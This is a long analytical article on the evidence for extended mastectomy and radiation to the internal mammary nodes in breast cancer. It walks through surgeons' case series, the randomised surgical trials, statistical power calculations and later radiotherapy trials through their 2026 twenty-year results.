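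Urban kept performing the extended operation after 1963. Some biographical accounts say he promoted it until that year, when ten-year survival rates convinced him that it worked no better than radical mastectomy. This would make him the best example of a surgeon who changed his mind after looking at his own records. *Have changing treatment patterns affected outcome for operable breast cancer?* (Cody, Laughlin and colleagues, 1991), which Urban co-wrote, reports on 1,288 women he treated between 1965 and 1978. The extended operation was one of the three he used. Memorial Hospital was still recommending it to some patients in 1981.

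Perhaps he stopped promoting it as widely in 1963, or gave up some larger version of it. Either way, he could have had ten-year results by then only for women treated by 1953, within about a year of his first paper. Those results would have been weak evidence for a final judgment for or against it.

In the later series, Urban performed fewer extended and radical mastectomies and used less radiotherapy after surgery between 1965 and 1978, while the share of patients alive without recurrence after ten years rose by 11 per cent. This trend is weak evidence that smaller operations save lives, because other things changed too. Cody and colleagues found that women were arriving with earlier cancers, and from 1975 many could have chemotherapy with several drugs after surgery. Survival without recurrence rose by 12 per cent even among women with no cancer in their nodes.

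The paper concluded that drug treatment would fulfil its promise only if doctors also diagnosed cancer earlier and kept "maximal local control" of the disease. The series does not show that the extended operation was useless, but someone who thought wide surgery unnecessary could accept every number in the paper and still disagree with that conclusion.

### What the records could settle

*The influence of untreated internal mammary metastases* describes 113 women whose internal mammary nodes were sampled during a radical mastectomy but otherwise left in place. The samples contained cancer in 25 women (22 per cent), and 20 of them had no further treatment unless the disease returned. If cancer left in these nodes often kills patients who would otherwise live, these women should have done worse than others with similar disease in the armpit.

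The 25 women with cancer in the internal mammary nodes had more local recurrences and more deaths within ten years than women whose samples were clear. But they also tended to have cancer in the armpit nodes, and the researchers could not show that the internal mammary nodes had a separate effect on survival. Comparing survival is a better test than counting diseased nodes, but with so few affected women it could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers also found no advantage for the five women who had radiation or hormonal treatment by castration, but five patients are too few to show whether treatment helped.

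In 1967, however, *Extended mastectomy for cancer of the breast* reported on women whose internal mammary nodes had been removed. Those with cancer in both the armpit and the internal mammary nodes had a very poor outlook, but those with cancer only in the internal mammary nodes did unexpectedly well. The extended operation should help this second group most, and their good results may mean that it cured them. But cancer that has reached only these nodes may also be less dangerous, in which case many of the women would have lived anyway. Without similar women whose nodes were left in place, the records cannot show which explanation is right.

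The paper favoured removing the nodes but held that a decision would have to wait for a coordinated clinical study, because its authors' own cases could not settle the question. Surgeons' records gave good reason to doubt both the large gains that some surgeons reported and the claim that the operations were equivalent, and so good reason to run a trial. But such records did not prompt every trial. The Copenhagen trial began in 1951, before anyone had long-term results to review.

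More records would not have removed any difference in how surgeons had chosen the patients. With ten times as many patients, Caceres could have cut the five-year margin of error from about ten percentage points to three, which is close to what it would take to detect a realistic benefit. But if patient selection had biased the result, the narrower margin would have made that result look more certain.

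## The randomised trials of the extended operation

At least four groups of doctors ran randomised trials of extended mastectomy. The largest trial drew patients from several hospitals, two of which, in Milan and in Villejuif near Paris, later published results for their own patients. Treating each paper as a separate trial therefore counts some of the women two or three times.

| Trial | Enrolment | Women enrolled | Alternative to the extended operation |
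|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 1951–57 | 666 | Removal of the breast alone, then radiotherapy |
| International (including Milan and Villejuif) | 1963–68 | 1,580 | Radical mastectomy |
| Chicago | 1973–82 | 123 | Radical mastectomy |
| Shikoku, Japan | 1986–89 | 207 | Modified radical mastectomy, with drugs in both groups |

### Copenhagen: two ways of treating the same nodes

At the Radium Center in Copenhagen, every woman with breast cancer received a record number before a doctor examined her. Women with even numbers were assigned to the extended operation, and those with odd numbers to a simple mastectomy, which removes only the breast, followed by radiotherapy. *Extended radical mastectomy versus simple mastectomy followed by radiotherapy*, the trial's fifty-year follow-up by Johansen, Kaae and colleagues, reports that the doctors did not tell the women about this, as was usual at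 the time.

A woman's record number was unrelated to her health, but it let the examining doctor see which treatment she had been allocated. He might have judged her unfit for the longer operation when he would have passed her for the shorter one.

After this examination the doctors excluded 241 of the 666 women. They thought the tumour too advanced for surgery in 107 cases. Another 69 women were in poor general health, nine refused an operation, and most of the other 56 preferred their local hospital. The doctors called the tumour inoperable in 63 of the 334 women due to have the extended operation and in 44 of the 332 others. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twenty. Examining by touch, the doctors also recorded cancer in the armpit in 129 women in the extended group and 101 in the other. Johansen and colleagues consider the groups similar and the exclusions unlikely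 to have biased the results. They may be right, but comparing all 666 women is safer, because doctors' judgments then cannot affect who is counted.

By September 2007 all but six of the women had died, 330 in each group. Total deaths after fifty years reveal little about the surgery, because nearly all the women would have died by then anyway. The causes of death are more informative. Breast cancer killed 216 women after simple mastectomy and radiotherapy and 214 in the extended group. Those deaths stopped 20 to 25 years after treatment, and the curves for the two groups had stayed together until then. Heart disease and other cancers killed more women in the radiotherapy group (54 against 38), which might be a harm of 1950s radiation or chance. More women in the extended group died of other causes, which made the totals equal.

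The calculation applied earlier to Caceres's records gives a margin of about seven percentage points either way, so the extended operation could have prevented up to eight breast cancer deaths per hundred women or added up to six. The imbalance in the armpit findings also put the extended group at a disadvantage. If women with such nodes were 30 points more likely to die of breast cancer, that group's expected death rate was about 2.5 points higher from the start, and the operation could have had a benefit of that size even though deaths in the two groups were nearly equal.

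Johansen and colleagues report recurrences only for the 425 women who remained after the exclusions. At ten years, distant spread was about equally common in the two groups, at 47 per cent after simple mastectomy and radiotherapy and 46 per cent after the extended operation. Cancer had come back in or near the operated area in 22 per cent of women after simple mastectomy and radiotherapy and 27 per cent after the extended operation. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of better local control, the one benefit that even sceptics had granted the extended operation. One year after surgery, the upper arm or forearm had swollen by two centimetres or more in 4 per cent of the women who had the simple mastectomy and 12 per cent of those who had the extended operation.

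The extended group's results include 25 women who never had the extended operation. Two refused it, eight were too ill, and in fifteen the surgeon found during the procedure that he could not complete it. All 25 had the simple operation and radiotherapy instead, but the researchers kept them in the group they had been assigned to. This slightly weakens the comparison between treatments, but excluding them would have been worse because it would have removed some of the sickest women from only one group.

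The Copenhagen trial doesn't show what removing the internal mammary nodes added, because the women in the other group had radiotherapy to those nodes. The radiotherapists aimed two beams across the chest wall, covering the internal mammary chain, and two more at the armpit and the area above the collarbone. They gave 18 treatments over three weeks, at a dose they had to lower because of skin damage. If treating these nodes saves lives, it would have done so in both groups. The trial therefore supports replacing the extended operation with a small one plus radiation, but it doesn't show whether the nodes behind the ribs needed treatment at all.

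### The international trial

Lacour, a surgeon at the Institut Gustave Roussy, the cancer hospital in Villejuif, led the trial that did isolate the extra step. Between 1963 and 1968, surgeons enrolled women with tumours smaller than seven centimetres and no known distant spread. All had a radical mastectomy, and some were randomly assigned to have their internal mammary nodes removed as well. Caceres, whose records from Peru had been too few to support a conclusion, was one of the investigators.

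Lohrisch (2001), in *Increased Mortality Risk Associated With Medial Breast Tumors*, a review of treatment for these nodes, counts 1,580 women in the trial. Cody and Urban (1995), in *Internal Mammary Node Status*, count 1,453 from four institutions, which is probably the number the investigators could analyse. They report that the extended operation had no advantage in overall or recurrence-free survival at five or ten years. Urban had made the operation famous and performed it for decades, so he had no motive to play down a benefit.

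According to Lohrisch's figures, surgeons found diseased internal mammary nodes in 138 of the 703 women who had them removed, or about 20 per cent. Because the women were randomised, about the same share of the radical mastectomy group should have had diseased nodes left in place. Ten years later, the investigators detected no difference in survival between the two groups.

Lacour, Le and colleagues also found no difference in survival by type of operation in the records of 1,139 patients at Lacour's hospital (*Radical mastectomy and modified radical mastectomy in the treatment of breast cancer*).

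Almost half of the trial's patients, 737 women, had their surgery in Milan. Umberto Veronesi and his colleague Valagussa published the ten-year results for these women in 1981. Lohrisch gives survival as 60.7 per cent after radical mastectomy and 57.0 per cent after the extended operation. With about 368 women in each group, the margin of error on the difference is seven points either way, so the true effect of the extended operation could be anywhere from 11 fewer survivors per hundred to 3 more. This result leaves less room for a benefit than any other in this section. Veronesi's group reported on the same women again in 1999, after thirty years, and survival still did not differ.

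The Milan surgeons also found that cancer came back beside the breastbone in 3.7 per cent of women after radical mastectomy, although 20.5 per cent of the women who had the extended operation had diseased nodes there (cited in Morimoto, Monden and colleagues, 1994, *Five-Year Results of a Randomized Clinical Trial*). Most of the diseased nodes that surgeons left behind therefore never led to a recorded recurrence at that site. Some of the cancer may have stayed dormant for years, as Morimoto and colleagues suggest, and some women must have died of distant disease first. Lohrisch suggests that surgeons may also have recorded recurrences behind the ribs as distant spread, because they usually cannot operate on them. Even if the count is too low, local control gave surgeons little reason to perform the extended operation on everyone. On the recorded figures, it would have spared at most about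 one woman in 27 such a recurrence.

### Inner tumours with cancer in the armpit

In one subgroup of the international trial, women did live longer after the extended operation. These women had tumours in the centre or inner half of the breast and cancer in the armpit nodes. Cody and Urban count 192 of them and Lohrisch counts 190, about 13 per cent of the women analysed.

A surgeon asked in advance to name the group most likely to benefit would have chosen this one. Cody and Urban give the share of women in the trial with diseased internal mammary nodes:

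| | Central or inner tumour | Outer tumour |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer in the armpit | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| Cancer in the armpit | 36.2% | 21.9% |

Later reports on women whose internal mammary nodes were not treated also fit the idea. Lohrisch collects series from 1998 to 2000 in which women with inner tumours were between 1.2 and 2 times as likely to die as women with outer ones, although in most of the series fewer of the women with inner tumours had cancer in the armpit. This shows at most that women with inner tumours had more to gain from treatment of the nodes, and is not evidence that removing the nodes would have helped them.

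Neither review says that Lacour and his colleagues chose this subgroup before they saw the results. If they chose it afterwards, the difference is more likely to be due to chance. Tumour position and armpit status divide the patients into four subgroups. If the extended operation had no added effect in any of them, the chance that at least one would show a statistically significant difference is 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴), and in about half of those cases the difference would favour it. Dividing the women by tumour size as well would raise the chance further. Cody and Urban, who took the finding seriously, concede that the statistical validity of such small subsets is open to question.

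The size of the benefit is another reason for doubt. With 96 women in each arm and about half of them surviving, a difference in survival has to reach roughly 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. Only 36 per cent of these women had diseased nodes for the operation to remove, so a gain of 14 points would mean that the operation saved about four in ten of the women with diseased nodes.

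Lohrisch reports that in series from before drug treatment, about a third of women with cancer in both sets of nodes were alive after ten years. If all of those survivors owed their lives to the extra surgery, the gain for the subgroup would be 12 points. Among 27 such women whom Urban treated with the extended operation, 53 per cent survived ten years, which would raise the maximum gain to 19 points. A gain of 14 points is therefore impossible on the first figure, and on the second it requires that about three-quarters of the survivors would have died after an ordinary radical mastectomy. Small subgroups tend to produce this kind of exaggeration, because a modest real effect reaches statistical significance in them only when chance has enlarged it.

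According to Cody and Urban, the surgeons at Villejuif followed their 243 patients for 15 years and saw the same advantage for inner tumours with armpit spread. The difference lasted, but the follow-up was not an independent test, because the Villejuif women were part of the original trial. If chance had put the healthier women in the extended group in the 1960s, that imbalance would still have affected the results 15 years later. The subgroup was also small, with about thirty women if Villejuif had the same mix of tumours as the whole trial.

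In Milan, Veronesi and Valagussa found no ten-year advantage in any group, whether they divided the women by tumour size, location or armpit status. On the same assumption about the mix, Milan contributed about 97 women to the subgroup, too few to rule out a benefit of less than 20 points. Still, the Milan result makes the overall figure harder to believe. If the half of the subgroup treated in Milan gained nothing, the other half must have gained about 28 points to produce an average of 14. For that to happen, the operation must have saved more than three-quarters of the women with diseased nodes in the other hospitals.

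The best independent support came from Chicago, where the surgeon Donald Ferguson began a trial in 1973 that enrolled 123 women over nearly nine years. One surgeon operated on 112 of them, all with confirmed invasive cancer, and the analysis covers only those women. Ten-year survival was 60 per cent after radical mastectomy and 74 per cent after the extended operation. The standard errors were seven and six points, so the true effect of the extended operation on survival could be anything from 4 points worse to 32 points better.

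Among the 62 per cent of women with central or inner tumours, survival was 60 per cent after the smaller operation and 86 per cent after the larger. Among the others, it was 58 and 56 per cent. The difference for central and inner tumours is significant (p = 0.025), and many later papers cite it as confirmation of Lacour's subgroup, but it includes women with no cancer in the armpit, whereas Lacour's subgroup did not. In the international trial, only 24 per cent of all women with central or inner tumours had diseased internal mammary nodes. Removing those nodes can hardly raise survival by 26 points when so few women have cancer in them, so a large part of the Chicago difference is almost certainly luck. A benefit of about 6 points, the lower end of the confidence interval, would be more believable.

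The Chicago trial also does not establish that a tumour's position matters. The researchers would have had to compare the effects in the two subgroups with each other to show that. The effects differ by 28 points, but the margin of error is 39 points either way because so few women had outer tumours.

Other evidence on tumour position is divided. A retrospective series of 1,195 women from the Institut Gustave Roussy linked treatment of the internal mammary nodes to longer survival when the tumour was on the inner side, but the series covers the years of the trial and probably includes some of the same patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *Specialized RT unnecessary for some breast cancer patients* describes a later French trial of radiation to these nodes, which enrolled 1,334 women and did not find that inner tumours made a difference. The women in Lacour's subgroup may well have benefited from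 the operation, but the case for this benefit rests on a good anatomical reason, one result that the investigators may have picked out afterwards, and one small trial whose estimate is too large to be true.

### The Japanese trial

The women in the first two trials had no chemotherapy. Lohrisch argues that this could have hidden a benefit of the extended operation, because distant deposits would kill many of the women whether or not surgeons removed the nodes behind the ribs. If drugs could destroy those deposits, diseased nodes might become the last place from which the cancer could spread, and removing them would matter more.

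In the Japanese trial, surgeons at eleven hospitals on the island of Shikoku enrolled 207 women between 1986 and 1989 and used envelopes to assign them to one of two operations. One was a modified radical mastectomy, which left the larger chest muscle in place. The other, more extensive, was Halsted's operation plus removal of the internal mammary nodes and the adjoining rib cartilages. All the women received mitomycin C on the day of surgery, then fluorouracil and tamoxifen for a year.

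Morimoto and colleagues report on 192 women, 96 in each group. Five-year survival was 93.2 per cent after the smaller operation and 92.4 per cent after the larger. The share alive without a recurrence was 87.2 and 82.7 per cent respectively, and the cancer had returned in 15 and 17 women. None of them had a recurrence beside the breastbone.

The paper concludes that removing these nodes is unnecessary in stage II breast cancer, but the trial was too small to show this. Only 9 of the 96 women in the extended group had diseased internal mammary nodes, all of them among the 51 with cancer in the armpit. If the other group was similar, the comparison depends on the outcomes of about eighteen women. Half of the patients had also been followed for less than five years, which is early to judge survival, since the Copenhagen patients went on dying of the disease for two decades. The survival difference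 has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points either way. The operations also differed in how they treated the chest muscle as well as the nodes, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of either.

The researchers also left out of their analysis four women who turned out not to have cancer, which is harmless, and eleven who dropped out because of "treatment failure or patient refusal". The trial had so few deaths that a handful of failed treatments could have changed the comparison. The Copenhagen researchers had handled such patients better thirty years earlier.

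So the trial did not refute Lohrisch's argument. It barely tested it.

### What a trial of 1,500 women could detect

Suppose that a trial has 1,453 women in two equal groups, and that 60 per cent survive ten years after the smaller operation, as in Milan. If both groups have the same true survival, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 726.5) = 0.0257, or 2.57 percentage points.

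An observed difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 5 points. If the real gain were 5 points, chance would put the observed difference below that threshold about half of the time, and the researchers would miss the gain. The usual standard is a chance of at least 80 per cent of detecting a real effect, a probability known as the trial's power. That requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84 to allow for chance), or about 7 points in the international trial.

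| True gain in ten-year survival (points) | Chance that 1,453 women would reveal it | Women needed for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 8,300 |
| 5 | 50% | 2,900 |
| 7 | 79% | 1,500 |
| 10 | 98% | 700 |

According to Lohrisch, the planners of a later European radiation trial aimed to recruit 3,780 women so that they could detect a gain of 5 percentage points in ten-year survival. That was more than twice as many women as Lacour had.

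A gain of 7 points was probably never likely. About 20 per cent of the women in the international trial had diseased internal mammary nodes, so the operation would have had to save more than a third of them. Halsted's results for the neck nodes had suggested a gain closer to three lives per hundred operations. *Efficacy and Safety of the Addition of Internal Mammary Irradiation* pools five modern radiation trials, with 10,994 women, and estimates that treating the internal mammary nodes lowered the death rate by 9 per cent. Where 60 per cent of patients would otherwise survive, that is a gain of just under 3 points. The comparison is imperfect, because these trials tested radiation rather than surgery, and most of the women had higher-risk disease and better drugs. But if the extended operation had done as much good, its largest trial would have had about one chance in five of showing the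 benefit.

Lohrisch also objects that the surgeons enrolled too many women who had nothing to gain. Four in five had healthy internal mammary nodes, so including them could only dilute any measured benefit. A trial of the same size confined to women with inner tumours and cancer in the armpit could indeed have detected a smaller benefit, with the operation saving one in five of those with diseased nodes rather than more than one in three. Enrolment would have been slow, since the international trial found fewer than 200 such women in about five years. The result would also have been weak evidence about routine use of the operation on everyone else, which some surgeons were proposing.

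These trials found no difference, but they vary in how large an effect they leave possible. The Japanese results are compatible with almost any effect worth discussing. The international trial makes a gain of 10 points very unlikely, and the Milan results make even 5 points doubtful. No trial supports the 38-point benefit in the Oregon records among women whose nodes were clear. All the trials are compatible with a gain of 2 or 3 points, and also with a loss of the same size, since the Milan patients did slightly worse with more surgery.

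No trial can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can decide beforehand on the smallest benefit that would justify the harm and enrol enough women to rule out a benefit that large. The extended operation took hours longer and opened the chest wall. A surgeon might have required a benefit of 5 percentage points to perform it, while a patient of forty might have accepted it for 2. The reviews of Lacour's trial mention no such threshold, and the trial was far too small to rule out a benefit of 2 points.

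Cody and Urban concluded in 1995 that the survival benefit of the operation was "unproven (and probably unprovable)", because doctors were diagnosing the disease ever earlier. In the Japanese trial in Shikoku, only 9 per cent of women had diseased internal mammary nodes and more than 90 per cent survived five years. If the operation saved 15 per cent of the women with diseased nodes, it would have saved about 1.4 women per hundred in this trial, compared with 3 per hundred in Lacour's. A trial would have needed more than 9,000 women to detect a benefit of 1.4 per hundred.

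## Why the extended operations ended, and what radiation to the same nodes later showed

No single trial ended the extended mastectomy. By 1972, American surgeons were using it in only 0.3 per cent of breast cancer cases. The first results of Lacour's international trial came later, in 1976, according to Veronesi, Stafyla and colleagues (2012) in *Breast cancer*. The Copenhagen trial could have produced five-year survival figures from about 1962, but both of its groups had treatment to the internal mammary nodes, so it gave surgeons no reason to leave those nodes untreated.

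Surgeons who performed the operation could see the extra hours, the hole in the chest wall and the swollen arms without a trial, but they could not see the benefit. If the operation saved three more women in every hundred, a surgeon who did twenty a year would have saved one extra patient about every twenty months, without knowing which one.

Two later developments also help to explain why surgeons did not return to the extended operation, though neither can explain why it was already rare in 1972. Bernard Fisher began his trial of smaller operations in 1971 and published its ten-year results in 1985. Chemotherapy with several drugs after surgery became available to Urban's patients in 1975.

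### Giving up the radical mastectomy

Lacour's surgeons performed a radical mastectomy on every woman in their trial, so the results could not show whether Halsted's operation was itself too large. Most surgeons rejected the extension but went on removing chest muscles. In a 1971 poll of New Jersey surgeons, described in *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, 83 per cent preferred the radical mastectomy and 15 per cent performed the modified operation, which leaves one or both chest muscles in place. In a similar survey in 1977, 37 per cent were performing the radical operation and 60 per cent favoured the modified one. The report put the radical operation's share at about 15 per cent by 1981.

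These polls mix what surgeons preferred with what they did. In 1971, 83 per cent of New Jersey surgeons preferred the radical operation, but it made up 45 per cent of cases nationally in 1972. Still, a change in the wording of the question is unlikely to explain a fall from 83 to 37 per cent in six years.

Fisher's trial, NSABP B-04, was run by the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, an American research group. It enrolled patients until September 1974, so in 1977 some of them had been followed for only about three years, and it did not test the modified operation that surgeons were switching to. Many accounts still credit it with the change. There was little evidence for the modified operation. Angarita and colleagues describe a comparison that the London surgeon David Patey published in 1948, in which 46 women had the modified operation and 45 the standard one, with similar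 survival after three years. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* found few trials of the modified operation even in 1981.

Small British trials tested other alternatives. Brinkley and Haybittle randomly assigned 204 women with cancer in the armpit to radical mastectomy or removal of the breast alone, with radiotherapy in both groups. When they reviewed the patients in 1971, 49.2 per cent were alive after the radical operation and 46.4 per cent after the smaller one. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points either way. In 1972 Atkins and colleagues found no significant difference in overall survival over ten years among 370 women who had either a radical mastectomy or removal of the tumour alone plus radiation.

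American surgeons therefore stopped removing the chest muscle based largely on uncontrolled records, the same kind of evidence that others had used to justify removing more. This was not necessarily inconsistent. A surgeon who is unsure whether two operations differ in survival has good reason to prefer the less damaging one, and the smaller operation left women with better movement and less swelling in the arm.

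Patients and earlier diagnosis mattered too. *Locoregional Treatment for Early-Stage Breast Cancer* cites the women's liberation movement and the American Cancer Society's 1976 recommendation of screening mammography, which led doctors to find smaller tumours. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* lists the feminist politics of the time among Fisher's own motivations.

### Fisher's theory and NSABP B-04

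Fisher, who worked in Pittsburgh, thought Halsted had misunderstood the lymph nodes. In his view, the nodes do not hold cancer back, and cancer cells can reach the blood at about the same time as they reach the nodes. Cancer in a node is then a sign that the disease has probably spread, rather than a stage on the way to spreading. Survival, he reasoned, depends mainly on whether the patient already has distant deposits and whether her body or a drug can control them, so removing more nodes should make little difference.

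B-04 put that prediction to a direct test. The researchers enrolled 1,765 women and analysed 1,665. For the 1,079 who had no cancer in the armpit that a doctor could feel, chance decided between three treatments:

- radical mastectomy;
- removal of the breast alone, followed by radiation to the chest wall and nodes;
- removal of the breast alone, with armpit surgery only if cancer appeared there later.

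The other 586 women had armpit nodes that doctors judged cancerous by touch, and they had either a radical mastectomy or removal of the breast followed by radiation.

*Ten-year results of a randomized clinical trial* (Fisher, Redmond and colleagues, 1985) reports that about 57 per cent of the women in each of the first three groups were alive after ten years, and about 38 per cent in each of the other two. The third group, whose armpit nodes the surgeons left in place, is the most informative. About 40 per cent of the women who had a radical mastectomy despite a normal examination turned out to have cancer in those nodes. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about 40 per cent of the third group must have had it too. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* notes that fewer than half of these women later developed visible disease in the armpit. The third group as a whole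 lived as long as the first two, although on Halsted's theory leaving so much cancer in place should have killed many of them.

*Locoregional Management of Breast Cancer* reports that among women with a normal armpit examination, the ten-year rate of local recurrence was 4.4 per cent after radical mastectomy, 1.1 per cent after removal of the breast plus radiation, and 7.7 per cent after removal of the breast alone. The radiation prevented recurrences but had no detectable effect on survival.

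Fisher told HealthDay, in *Mastectomies*, that patients therefore needed "systemic therapy", meaning drugs that reach the whole body, and that the trial had "opened the door for chemotherapy".

In 1985 his group went further and concluded that the differences in local treatment in the trial were not important in determining survival. In a more cautious later report, *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial*, Fisher, Jeong and colleagues (2002) compared the death rate after removal of the breast alone with the rate after radical mastectomy. The hazard ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 1.03 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23). Applied to a ten-year survival of 57 per cent, that interval runs from 4 more survivors per hundred women to 7 fewer. They acknowledged that "differences of a few percentage points cannot be excluded".

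B-04's radiotherapists treated the nodes behind the ribs along with the other nodes, and the 1985 paper concluded that this did not improve survival in women with inner tumours. But with about 360 women in each group, the trial could reliably have detected only a survival gain of about 10 percentage points or more. Fewer women had inner tumours, so a gain among them would have been even harder to detect.

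Other trials then tested even smaller operations. In Milan, Veronesi and his colleagues compared Halsted's radical mastectomy with removal of a quarter of the breast followed by radiotherapy, in 701 women with small tumours. Five-year survival, published in 1981, was 90.1 per cent after the radical mastectomy and 89.6 per cent after the smaller operation. Trials like this justified abandoning the radical mastectomy, but none of them tested the extended operation.

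### Radiation without opening the chest

If Fisher was entirely right, treating the internal mammary nodes by any means should save almost nobody. Researchers could use radiation to test this without cutting through the chest wall. Many studies have compared women who had radiation to these nodes with women who did not. The table gives five of the more recent ones. In two of them, the women who had this radiation also had radiation to other nodes.

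| Study | Women | Nodes irradiated in one group only | Follow-up | Alive with the radiation | Alive without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1,334 | Internal mammary | 10 years | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| MA.20 (Canadian-led) | 1,832 | Internal mammary, collarbone and armpit | 10 years | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Danish | 3,089 | Internal mammary | 15 years | 60.1% | 55.4% |
| EORTC 22922 (European) | 4,004 | Internal mammary and inner collarbone | 20 years | 61.0% | 61.8% |
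| Korean | 735 | Internal mammary | 7 years | 85.3%* | 81.9%* |

*Alive without a recurrence.

The French trial is the cleanest randomised test of the internal mammary nodes alone. In this trial, reported in *Ten-year survival results of a randomized trial of irradiation* (Hennequin, Bossard and colleagues, 2013), every woman received radiation to the chest wall and the nodes above the collarbone, and half also received it to the internal mammary nodes. The gain in ten-year survival was 3.3 points, plus or minus about 5. The paper reports a p-value of 0.8, which is surprisingly high for a gap of this size. A simple comparison of the ten-year percentages gives about 0.2, perhaps because the paper's test covered the whole survival curves instead. Hennequin and colleagues concluded that they had failed to show a benefit but could not rule out a moderate one. The Korean result was similar, with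 a difference of 3.4 points that chance could easily explain.

The Danish study gives the strongest result in favour of treatment, but it was not randomised. According to its first report, *DBCG-IMN*, doctors irradiated the internal mammary nodes of women with cancer in the right breast but not the left, to protect the heart. This is much better than letting doctors choose whom to treat, because a tumour's side has little to do with how dangerous it is. After eight years, survival was 3.7 percentage points higher among the women with right-sided cancer. *Internal Mammary Node Irradiation in Patients With Node-Positive Early Breast Cancer* (Thorsen, Overgaard and colleagues, 2022) later reported a gap of 4.7 points.

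Comparing women by the side of their tumour may exaggerate the benefit of irradiating the internal mammary nodes. All the women had other radiation, and more of it reaches the heart when the cancer is on the left. Heart damage from this ordinary treatment could therefore explain some of the extra deaths among women with left-sided cancer. From 2014, Danish guidelines offered internal mammary radiation to all patients with cancer in the armpit nodes, whichever side the tumour was on, using techniques designed to spare the heart.

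MA.20 does not show the effect of irradiating the internal mammary nodes alone, because women in the treated group also had radiation to the collarbone and armpit. At ten years, these women were more likely to be alive without a recurrence, but their overall survival was not significantly better. Lymphoedema, the lasting swelling that follows damage to the lymph vessels, affected 8.3 per cent of them and 4.5 per cent of the control group. Radiation to the armpit was probably responsible, because treating only the internal mammary nodes, which lie behind the ribs, should not block drainage from the arm.

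### The pooled result and the twenty-year result

*Radiotherapy to regional nodes in early breast cancer* (Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, 2023) pooled the records of 14,324 women from 16 trials of radiation to lymph nodes. It divided the trials by date because radiotherapy changed so much in the 1980s.

In the eight trials that began between 1989 and 2008, which included 12,167 women, radiation lowered the fifteen-year risk of dying of breast cancer by 3.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.9. Deaths from all causes fell by the same amount. The estimated reduction in breast cancer deaths was 1.6 points for women with no cancer in the armpit nodes, 2.7 for those with one to three affected nodes and 4.5 for those with four or more. Some of these trials also irradiated nodes outside the internal mammary chain, but *DEGRO practical guidelines*, a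 German guideline, notes that fewer than 10 per cent of the women had node radiation that left out the chain.

In the eight older trials, which began between 1961 and 1978, radiation did not reduce breast cancer deaths, and it increased deaths from other causes by 42 per cent, mostly after twenty years. Radiotherapists then usually aimed a single beam at the internal mammary nodes from the front, and the heart received an average dose of about 15 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) when the cancer was on the left.

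The pooled data are also relevant to the subgroup in Lacour's trial that seemed to benefit from surgery. In the newer trials, radiation lowered the breast cancer death rate by 20 per cent in women with central or inner tumours and by 6 per cent in women with outer ones. The difference between those effects could be chance (p = 0.069), and the evidence for a difference in deaths from all causes was weaker still (p = 0.40). But the difference is in the direction the anatomy would predict, and it is based on far more women than the surgical trials had.

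The finding on overall survival is less certain than the one on breast cancer deaths. When the Trialists' Group left out the Danish study because it was not randomised, the reduction in the overall death rate shrank from 10 to 7 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The paper describes the results as not materially changed, which is true of breast cancer deaths but understates the change for deaths overall. Most of the women had also been followed for less than fifteen years.

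Longer follow-up later changed the findings of the largest randomised trial, EORTC 22922, run by the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer. The trial enrolled 4,004 women between 1996 and 2004. In 2013 The ASCO Post ran the headline *Radiation to Chest Lymph Nodes Improves Survival in Early Breast Cancer*. Ten-year survival was 82.3 per cent with radiation and 80.7 per cent without, but the difference was statistically significant only after an adjustment. Breast cancer killed 259 of the women who received radiation and 310 of those who did not. The result surprised Cornelis van de Velde, a surgeon who chaired the congress, because earlier surgical studies had shown no difference. He thought guidelines would have to change.

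The twenty-year results came out in May 2026. Kaidar-Person, Weltens and colleagues (2026), in *Twenty-year results*, report the following:

| After 20 years | With the radiation | Without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of breast cancer | 18.6% | 22.4% | −3.8 |
| Died of another or unknown cause | 20.4% | 15.8% | +4.6 |
| Alive | 61.0% | 61.8% | −0.8 |

The radiation seems to have prevented breast cancer deaths, but other deaths cancelled out the gain. The other deaths appeared only after about fifteen years, so a trial that stopped at ten could not have found them. EORTC (2026) reports the same pattern among the 1,778 women who had central or inner tumours and no cancer in the armpit, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

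Heart damage is the most obvious possible explanation. Doctors recorded heart disease in 15.2 per cent of the treated women and 11.7 per cent of the others, and lung scarring in 6.3 and 3.2 per cent. However, the researchers' records of the causes of death are not good enough to confirm this explanation. They also suggest that women saved from breast cancer lived long enough to die of something else.

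That second explanation can account for only a small part of the increase. Among the women in the untreated group who did not die of breast cancer, about one in five died of another cause within twenty years. If the same proportion of the 3.8 women per hundred whom radiation saved from breast cancer died of other causes, that would add fewer than one death per hundred, but the actual increase was 4.6. Some of the deaths from unknown causes may have been due to breast cancer, which would shrink both the benefit and the harm.

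Zeidan, Mihalcik and Jimenez (2026), in *Long-term follow-up after regional nodal irradiation*, an editorial on the trial, argue that the extra deaths are unlikely to recur with modern equipment. They report an average heart dose of 18.3 gray in the treated group, while doctors now commonly aim for less than 3. If 18.3 is right, the trial's heart doses were no lower than those from the methods of the 1960s, although the Trialists' Group counted it among the newer, safer trials. The editorial's prediction is reasonable, but nobody has spent twenty years following women treated with today's techniques, and Zeidan and colleagues acknowledge that no data establish what caused the extra deaths.

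### What became of the claim that treating these nodes was useless

The surgical trials had not ruled out a gain of 2 or 3 points, and the radiation trials found a reduction of about that size in breast cancer deaths. It became detectable partly because the newer trials enrolled more women. Lacour's trial, with 1,453 women, had a good chance of finding a gain of 7 points. The EORTC researchers designed their trial to detect a rise in ten-year survival from 75 to 79 per cent, according to the ESTRO (2026) conference abstract. The newer trials, with 12,167 women in total, had a good chance of finding a gain as small as 2 to 3 points.

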